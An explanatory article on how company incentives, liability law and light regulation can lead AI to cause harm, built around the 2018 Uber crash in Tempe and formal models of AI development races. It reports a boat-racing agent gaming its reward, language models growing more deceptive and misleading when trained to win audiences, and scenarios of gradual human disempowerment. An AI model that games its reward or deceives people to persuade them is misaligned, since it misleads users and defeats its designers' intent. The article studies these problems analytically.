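# How corporate, legal and political incentives can lead AI to cause harm

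## Harm from AI without a misaligned system

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm even when it works much as its designers specified and nobody involved wishes anyone ill, although discussions of AI's dangers usually focus on misuse or unintended behavior. This kind of harm happens when the company that builds the system, the law that applies to it and the government that allows its public use give people incentives to accept a danger to others. A death in Arizona in 2018 is an unusually well documented example.

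On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo driven by experimental software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

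### What the car detected and why it did not brake

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and traveling at 44 miles per hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle and then as an unknown object, switched several times between the two, and later settled on a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

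The software did not register a coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It had also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, longer than the time that remained. Uber had also programmed the software to hold off braking for one second after it detected an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The software did not warn Vasquez when that second began. When it ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

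The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which could recognise pedestrians, but Uber's installation switched it off whenever the experimental software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated twenty variations of Herzberg's crossing. The car avoided her in seventeen and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research in Britain got a broadly similar result on a closed course, using a dummy pushing a bicycle. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its engineers had solved both technical problems by moving their radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which braking command would take priority.

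With both braking systems held back, safety depended on the operator. Uber had at first put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. In the autumn of 2017, after a tablet made logging simpler, it cut the crew to one, and it told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, which researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the computer driving. That night her phone was streaming a television programme, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash.

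A camera inside the car recorded all of this, but supervisors rarely reviewed such recordings, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed hers. Uber's testing arm had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, despite having no experience in safety management. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software did not account for them.

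The agency named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of precautions against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### How the law and the state responded

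Prosecutors eventually charged the operator, Vasquez, but not Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as Wamsley (2019) reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The same office wanted the police to investigate Vasquez further, according to Shepardson and Somerville (2019) in *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash*. Yavapai had the case because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had passed it on to avoid a possible conflict of interest. Maricopa had earlier taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019).

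The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest a machine who takes the blame for it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. The term only partly fits Vasquez, because she broke a company rule and, by the NTSB's calculation, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But Uber had given her a task that people consistently perform badly, had taken away the colleague who sat beside her, and had not watched the recordings that could have exposed the problem.

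Uber did bear some of the cost through civil law, settling with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whom Wamsley quoted, warned against reading the prosecutor's letter as an exoneration or as a guide to how courts would treat developers in future. Federal law bars the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident it describes, so a plaintiff could not have used the agency's conclusions about Uber's safety culture against the company.

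Arizona required very little of companies that wanted to test automated cars. A 2015 executive order allowed the cars on public roads with or without a person inside, provided that someone could direct the vehicle if necessary, and required no application. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, called for a written statement from companies testing empty cars. This did not apply to Uber, which kept an operator in every car. Uber also broke no federal rule by switching off the Volvo's emergency braking, because federal standards did not require such a system. The federal road safety regulator invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

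Rules this light make a state convenient for testers, though the investigation did not establish that Arizona kept them light to attract Uber. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not change the requirements. In November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had.

### The basic terms

A *misaligned system* is an AI system that pursues an objective its designers or users did not intend. Uber's car was bad at classifying what it detected, but it was not misaligned in this sense. It held back from braking because its designers had designed it to.

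An *incentive* is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive than another to whoever is choosing. Uber could run more cars with the same staff by putting one operator in each car. Incentives can also favour caution. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary testing permit after the crash, and all six developers testing there obtained one, which state officials attributed to its value as a stamp of approval.

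The danger from Uber's choice fell largely on people like Herzberg, who had no say in how many operators sat in the car. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and so doesn't influence the decision-maker. The settlement made Uber pay for part of the harm, but only after Herzberg's death. A company that expects to pay for harm may take more care to prevent it, which is the reasoning behind liability rules.

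A *principal–agent problem* is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interest when you cannot see all they do. Here, Uber was the principal and Vasquez was the agent. In the usual form of the problem, the principal cannot watch the agent, but Uber had cameras and seldom used them. The public was also a principal, since it relied on Arizona to supervise testing, and Arizona had no application process that would have let it learn how Uber tested.

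A *proxy measure* is an easily measured quantity used in place of the thing that matters. Vasquez had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures attention to the road. A clearer example is California's requirement that companies report how often their software disengages during testing. A company can improve its figure by setting the software to carry on for longer in doubtful situations, which makes the car more dangerous. The NTSB noted this criticism of the rule in its report.

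### The structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, used the Tempe crash to argue that the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves too much out. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, where a person misused the technology or the system went wrong. Remedies then tend to stop at better engineering or punishing a culprit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding what they called a structural perspective, which looks at the situation in which people make their choices.

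The perspective covers both how AI changes the situations people act in and how existing situations shape the way people build and use AI. As an example of the first, if AI lets one state track another's missile submarines, which had been safe from attack, the second state may escalate early in a crisis because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash as an example of the second. On their account, engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

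That account appeared nine months before the final crash report, and the later findings support only some of it. The NTSB confirmed that Uber had deliberately restricted emergency braking. But it recorded that Uber added the one-second delay out of concern about false alarms, and that Volvo's system was disabled because of radar interference and conflicting brake commands. It did not discuss rivalry or careers. Both explanations could be true, since a car that brakes for no reason is both dangerous and embarrassing. Still, the claim about competitive pressure on the engineers has weaker support than the claim about the second operator, because Uber itself said that wanting more test cars was a reason for that decision. Formal models of competition can show how such pressure might work, but not whether it influenced these engineers.

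Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective is based on the assumption that in many situations the level of risk would stay much the same if a single actor behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. *Structural risk* is therefore risk that comes from the situation in which people and organisations act and would largely remain if one of them behaved differently.

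Had Vasquez watched the road in Tempe, she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But replacing her with a more careful operator would have done little to reduce the danger from the whole fleet. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and although it checked video infrequently, it had already caught 18 people across the company breaking the phone rule in under a year. A different decision by Uber would have made far more difference, so the company deserves more of the responsibility than a purely structural reading would give it. Even so, Arizona's rules would have let the next company make the same choices.

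### Objections to the idea

Incentives contribute to almost any harm, so a category of "structural risks" could end up including everything. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a co-author, accepts much of this objection. It argues that if any risk can be examined structurally, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. The post treats structure as one perspective to use alongside others, valuable because it helps people find places to intervene. One can still ask how far a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. In the comments, one co-author later went further and called the abstraction mostly unnecessary, since it was enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of them.

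The defence partly succeeds. At Tempe, the perspective does identify specific places to intervene, such as the size of the crew, the review of recordings and the missing permit process. But it does not help determine whether an incentive caused the harm, and citing "competitive pressure" alone does not explain a death.

Rohin Shah raised a different objection in the discussion of Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He said that "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame a manufacturer for an accident. Krueger conceded the rhetorical point, but replied that talk of accidents leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when incentives are pushing them towards less caution. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman of the NTSB,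 also refused to call the Tempe crash an accident, because it was predictable and avoidable. His statement criticised Vasquez, Uber and the federal regulator together. The structural perspective allows for such criticism, because an incentive can explain why a company took a risk without excusing it.

### When both causes are present

Harm from AI can have institutional causes and also involve a misaligned system, and each can make the other worse. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) separates three sources of misalignment: the system's objective, the information people have about the system, and whose interests it serves. Fixing one need not fix the others. The paper's example is predictive policing, in which software learns from past arrests. Arrest records are a biased proxy, so the system has a poor objective. They also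 hide the problem from the people who would need to know about it. The communities most affected have the least power to get the system corrected, and better software alone would not change that.

More speculative scenarios combine the two causes over a longer period. Whittlestone describes stories in which competent people without bad intentions hand more and more control to advanced AI systems, because that is the only way to stay competitive, until the systems control the future. The handover is dangerous because the systems are misaligned, and competition keeps people from stopping it. Similarly, if the car's software at Tempe had been pursuing an unintended goal, the absence of a second operator and the unwatched recordings would have mattered just as much.

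The Tempe findings rest on sensor data, video and interviews, more evidence than most claims about incentives and AI have, but they concern one crash that investigators examined because someone died, so they cannot show how often similar pressures end without harm. Other kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions, which may not hold for any real company. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a reward on an AI system's conduct, though in conditions the experimenters chose. Measurements of deployed systems capture real use but often leave the cause unclear. Public inquiries can reconstruct who knew what, usually in cases already known to have gone wrong. Companies decide what to publish about themselves. Lobbying and election records show who spent money and on what, and much less often what the money changed. Surveys record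 what people believe or are willing to say. A claim that incentives caused a particular harm therefore needs evidence of the incentive, the decision it influenced and the resulting damage, and a single kind of source seldom provides all three.

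## Theory of races, unpaid costs and poorly measured goals

Competition can push developers into risks each would rather avoid. It can also harm outsiders without harming the developers. Game theorists and economists have modeled both problems, and the simplest model has only two companies with two options each.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems, and each must choose between developing carefully and going fast. If both are careful, each earns 6 units of profit. If only one goes fast, it takes most of the market and earns 9, while the other earns 2. If both go fast, neither gets ahead, both lose money from their mistakes, and each earns 4. Each company that goes fast also does 4 units of harm to outsiders, which does not appear in either company's accounts.

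| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 2, B earns 9 |
| **A goes fast** | A earns 9, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Company A earns more by going fast, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns 9 by going fast and 6 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. The same is true for B, so both go fast and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 6 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither company can do better by changing only its own choice.

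Each company loses 2 from the race, so both have a reason to want an agreement to be careful. Outsiders lose 8, but that gives the companies no reason to do anything. If the companies earned 7 each when both went fast, they would have nothing to negotiate about, and outsiders would still lose 8.

If a court or regulator charges 4 to any company that goes fast, a fast company earns 5 against a careful rival, while a careful one earns 6. Against a fast rival, a fast company earns 0 and a careful one earns 2, so being careful is now better in both cases. A charge of 1 is too small to change the companies' choices, because going fast still earns 8 rather than 6 against a careful rival, and 3 rather than 2 against a fast one. The companies race as before and earn a little less, and the outsiders are no safer. In this game, the charge must exceed 3 for each company to prefer being careful whatever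 its rival does. If the charge is between 2 and 3, each company prefers to do the opposite of its rival.

A company's incentives depend on the charge it expects to pay. A fine of 40 averages 4 per offender if one offender in ten pays it, and 1 if only one in forty does. The expected charge also falls if a company is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay full damages, or if the industry has captured the regulator that sets the fine. *The Suicide Region* (2025) models developers who can either race or wait. In the model, the race stops only if developers themselves bear the cost of ruin, and waiting becomes worthwhile only once their liability passes a critical level.

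Some published race models have a different structure. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces a game by Domingos and Han in which two companies compete over a hidden number of rounds for a final prize. In each round, an unsafe company earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, while a safe company earns 1.0 and 0.6 respectively. A company that considered only the current round would always choose unsafe work, and two unsafe companies earn more per round than two safe ones. However, each unsafe choice raises the company's own risk of a later setback.

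### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s* and the highest score wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of coming first.

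Only the winner's precautions affect whether its project succeeds, with probability *s*, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

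The result is easiest to derive when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*.
- It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These have probability 1/*n*, so it loses *ε*/*n*.

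The team keeps cutting precautions until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity. More teams increase the risk because each is less likely to win, and a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins.

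Armstrong and colleagues solved two further cases. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins. Its safety level can be as high as its lead over the runner-up divided by *e* without losing it the race, so a closer race is more dangerous. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *µ* is 2.

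| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The other patterns have exceptions. When *µ* and *e* are both low, a race in which everyone knows every team's strength can be safer than one in which teams know only their own. And if teams know only their own strength and *µ* is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak, reckless team becomes less likely to win.

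The finding about information depends on the rule that the highest score wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, varied that rule in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn about each other may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge was less risky than private knowledge except in highly decisive races.

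Enmity can also change with the terms of the competition. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to share any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such promises to the Armstrong model. If the teams sign before a clear leader emerges, sharing can in theory restore full safety and leave every team better off in expectation. A team that will receive part of the winner's prize has less reason to take risks to win, so the clause works much like a reduction in enmity (*e*). The clause must be binding, because the eventual winner will have good reason to regret signing it.

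### Why other models disagree

None of these races includes customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the ordinary economics of product safety, in which competition can make products safer. (All three worked at the AI developer OpenAI.) If buyers can tell how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, a careless company loses sales and reputation. Liability law and regulation add to the cost of failure. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that the market, liability law and regulation already make these companies pay for much of the harm they cause.

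They expected the same forces to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety, and even developers struggle to predict its failures. Much of the harm falls on third parties. For example, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend is sold to courts but can hurt the defendant. Regulators may know too little to set good rules, and companies can move elsewhere to avoid them.

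Askell and colleagues also conceded that their race depends on an advantage to being first, which may not exist. Companies that enter later can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if that is worth more than a head start, companies have much less reason to rush. Their disagreement with the Armstrong model therefore comes from different assumptions about how much a company loses when it causes a safety failure and how much it gains by being first.

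They list five conditions that help rivals to cooperate, and four of them correspond to numbers in the two-developer game. Cooperation is easier if companies gain more when both are careful (the 6), if a careful company loses less to a fast rival (the 2), if a company gains less by going fast while its rival is careful (the 9), and if companies gain less when both race (the 4). The fifth condition is trust, which would not help in the original game. A company that was certain its rival would be careful would still go fast, because it would get 9 instead of 6.

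Trust becomes important when a disaster would also hurt the companies. Suppose that if one or both companies go fast, each has an expected loss of 4. A company that goes fast alone now earns 5 and its careful rival earns −2, while two fast companies earn 0 each. A company now does better by being careful if its rival is careful (6 rather than 5), but it still does better by going fast if its rival goes fast (0 rather than −2). This makes the game a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which both companies are careful and another in which both race.

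*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this reasoning to argue that an agreement between the United States and China, or between companies, is more feasible than many people assume. Suppose winning has a value of *W*, disaster has a value of −*D*, and the winner's system causes disaster with probability *p*. Building alone then has an expected value of (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative whenever *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 10%.

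The weak point is the value of *W*. One commenter observed that a leader who hopes advanced AI will save him from ageing and death may put an enormous value on building it soon. Each side would also need a way to verify that the other had stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

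*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), from the University of Chicago and Vanderbilt University, also models firms that would suffer from any catastrophe, but its results are less hopeful. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe and so may as well try to win.

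Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. This result is impossible in the Armstrong model, where teams have no budget and safety only slows them down. The result implies that limiting computing power, a common proposal for slowing a race, could make development less safe in a market with few firms.

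In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a summary of the research, a company that credibly commits to moving slowly causes its competitors to slow down too. Firms in this model choose how fast to go, and they have less need for speed when their rivals are slower. In the two-developer game, the same promise would only give the rival a payoff of 9. The summary also suggests that companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule would free them from pressure from rivals.

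Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that research to make a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use a more powerful version that is more likely both to win and to cause a disaster for both states. Suppose the powerful version has a 40% chance of disaster and the weaker one 10%, and a state considers 40% too risky. If research lowers the powerful version's risk to 20%, the state may switch to it from the weaker version, doubling the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. Further research could eventually bring the risk below 10%.

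Economists call this risk compensation. It occurs here because states choose how powerful a version to use, whereas in the Armstrong model a team chooses its level of safety directly. Higher enmity makes the problem less likely because hostile states will already be using dangerous versions, so any improvement in those versions is a real gain. Apart from this effect, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

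The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also differs from Armstrong's on close races. A state that is far behind tends to give up, and one that has caught up has less need to take risks. The dangerous state is hostile, capable and slightly behind, because it can still win by cutting corners. In Armstrong's model, the weaker team can never win this way when all capabilities are known. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader may be able to persuade a rival that is slightly behind to hold back by sharing other technical knowledge. When the rewards for winning are high, though, this works only if the gap between the two is moderate.

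### When pay depends on what is easy to measure

Race models treat a company as a single decision-maker, but the people inside it respond to their own pay and career prospects. A company that wants both speed and safety may still reward only speed, because speed is easier to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, and a simplified version of their argument follows.

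An engineer divides her time between speed and safety. She has no preference between them and is happy to work 10 hours a day, so on a fixed salary she gives 5 hours to each, as her manager asks. Then the company adds a bonus for every hour's worth of progress towards release. An hour on speed is no more tiring than an hour on safety and now earns her more, so she spends all her time on speed. She may even work 12 hours a day. If the product is worthless without some safety work, the company pays her more and gets nothing of value.

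The engineer's complete indifference makes this example extreme. Suppose instead that she cares somewhat about safety, and that effort on one task makes effort on the other more tiring. Let *a* be her effort on speed, *s* her effort on safety, *b* the bonus for speed and *m* the value she puts on safety, out of professional pride or fear of blame. Let *k*, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the tasks compete for her time and attention. She chooses *a* and *s* to maximise

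*ba* + *ms* − *a*²/2 − *s*²/2 − *kas*.

At her best choice, a little more effort on either task brings no further benefit, which gives *b* = *a* + *ks* and *m* = *s* + *ka*. Solving the two equations for safety gives

*s* = (*m* − *kb*)/(1 − *k*²).

Raising the bonus lowers safety effort, which reaches zero at *b* = *m*/*k*. With *k* = 0.5 and *m* = 2, a bonus of 2 leaves safety effort at 1.33, a bonus of 3 halves that effort, and a bonus of 4 eliminates it. The engineer is equally conscientious in all three cases, since *m* stays the same.

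The result depends on *k*. If the tasks do not compete, the bonus does no harm to safety. If *k* is negative, because careful testing saves time on later repairs, a reward for speed increases safety work. Anyone who uses the theory to criticise a bonus scheme therefore has to show that the two kinds of work compete.

When a measurable task competes with a hard-to-measure one for a worker's time, it can be better to weaken the reward for the measurable task. Holmström and Milgrom's example was paying teachers a fixed salary instead of tying pay to test scores, so that they do not neglect creative problem-solving to drill pupils for tests. The same reasoning favours giving safety work to someone whose pay does not depend on speed. Uber's testing arm instead gave it to the head of operations.

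### Incomplete contracts and AI objectives

An employer who pays for the wrong thing and a programmer who rewards an AI system for the wrong thing have a similar problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) works out the comparison in detail. An ideal contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts never do, because nobody can foresee every situation, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter.

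Designers of AI systems face the same obstacles when they write a reward function, the rule that tells a system in training how good each outcome is. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", much as economists regard gaps in contracts. They also apply the multitask result to self-driving cars. Designers can easily reward a car for arriving quickly, but not for accommodating other drivers, so they may need to reward speed less strongly than they could.

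People cope with incomplete contracts better than machines cope with incomplete rewards. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and one day a vase is in his path. He walks around it, even though his contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing terms. He knows that a court or his employer would hold him responsible for breaking it, and that he would blame himself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to give AI systems access to norms from outside their reward functions, though they do not show how to build such a system.

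The vase example predates today's language models, which are trained on vast amounts of human writing and can usually infer that nobody wants the vase broken. But a system can represent a norm accurately and still be rewarded for something else.

The comparison also has limits. A worker already has his own interests, so the contract has to give him a reason to do what the employer wants, whereas designers give an AI system its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that once training has given a system a flawed objective, its actions can conflict with its designers' wishes, just as an employee's can conflict with an employer's.

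Two of their reasons for incomplete rewards are that designers may choose not to spend more effort specifying what they want, and that they may release a system now and plan to correct its rewards later. Both choices are more attractive to a developer that fears losing a race, so competition could lead to misaligned systems as well as poorly tested ones.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why companies and governments serve people as well as they do, and whether they would continue to if AI did most of the work. People influence these institutions deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But companies also serve people because they need workers and customers, and governments because they need taxpayers and officials. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of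 national income has gone to workers for more than a century.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that that need disappears if AI systems become cheaper and better than people at nearly all of this work. A firm that insists on human oversight loses to competitors that don't. Workers and employers invest less in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines even more necessary. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These pressures reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

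Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable or even become richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Both outcomes could happen without a sudden takeover or a conspiracy among AI systems, even if each system did what its designers intended.

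Earlier technologies displaced many workers and still left most people better off, which seems to count against this argument. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly every mental task. Their whole case depends on this possibility, because institutions will continue to need people if people keep a lasting advantage in a substantial share of valuable work.

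A more direct objection is that institutions already look after many people whose labour they do not need. Retired people receive pensions and children receive schooling, partly because voters insist on it and partly because others care about them. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil, and the country is still a democracy. These cases show that institutions can stay responsive for reasons other than economic need. But pensioners live among workers whom the state does need, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. The examples therefore give some reason to hope that good institutions can survive a loss of economic leverage, but less reason to hope that they would survive if almost everyone lost it at once.

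Another objection is that people would notice and resist, especially if they had capable AI advisers that served them faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would have to resist through the same governments, markets and media that were slipping out of their control. That makes resistance difficult, but they do not show that it would fail, and a slow process leaves time to try. Their claim that institutions behave well because they depend on human labour is also hard to test, since they admit that nobody has seen a society without that dependence.

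### From possibility to evidence

A formal model can show that good intentions are not enough to prevent a harmful race. In the two-developer game, neither company wants to hurt anyone, but outsiders still lose 8. Models can also show which conditions such a result depends on, such as the size of the expected charge, the value of a small lead or how much safety work competes with speed.

The models cannot show how often those conditions hold. The 60% risk of disaster for five hostile teams depends on an assumed value of *µ* that nobody has measured. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that its model has only two players, who each choose once between two policies, and that real national policy comes from many people with different aims. In the Armstrong model, teams also choose only once, and the race ends when one of them wins. If a real developer paused, that would not refute the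 two-developer game, because the developer's payoffs may have differed from those in the game.

Applying the game to Uber's decision to put one operator in each car requires knowing what the company expected to gain from running more cars and what it expected to pay if a car killed someone. Crash investigators have little reason to establish either figure, and companies seldom publish them.

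## Laboratory experiments on rewards and conduct

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs, so nobody has to reconstruct what a company expected to gain or lose. The experimenter can also change one reward, rerun the same situation and compare the results. Researchers have done this with AI systems that advertise, give advice and set prices, and with people who hand their work to AI systems.

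### Training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and then checked whether the models' messages stayed truthful. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Each has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. The instructions for all three tasks said to stay faithful to the source. For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both pitches, wrote their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model further on the pitch that most customers chose and discarded the other. In a second version of the training,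 the model also learned to predict the customers' written thoughts. El and Zou used the same steps for the speeches and posts, with simulated voters and readers.

El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. A stronger model, GPT-4o, read the messages and flagged several kinds of misconduct. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged.

| | Qwen before | Qwen trained on choices | Qwen trained on choices and thoughts | Llama before | Llama trained on choices | Llama trained on choices and thoughts |
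|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

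Every kind of misconduct became more common in both models after training, except disinformation in Llama's posts, which became less common. The trained models also won more often than their untrained versions when the two competed. Llama won about 56% of these contests in sales, and Qwen won up to 57.5% on social media.

The headline figures are relative increases, which make small changes look large. The best known, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's change from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27. El and Zou ran each check three times, and the results for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so a difference this small may be noise.

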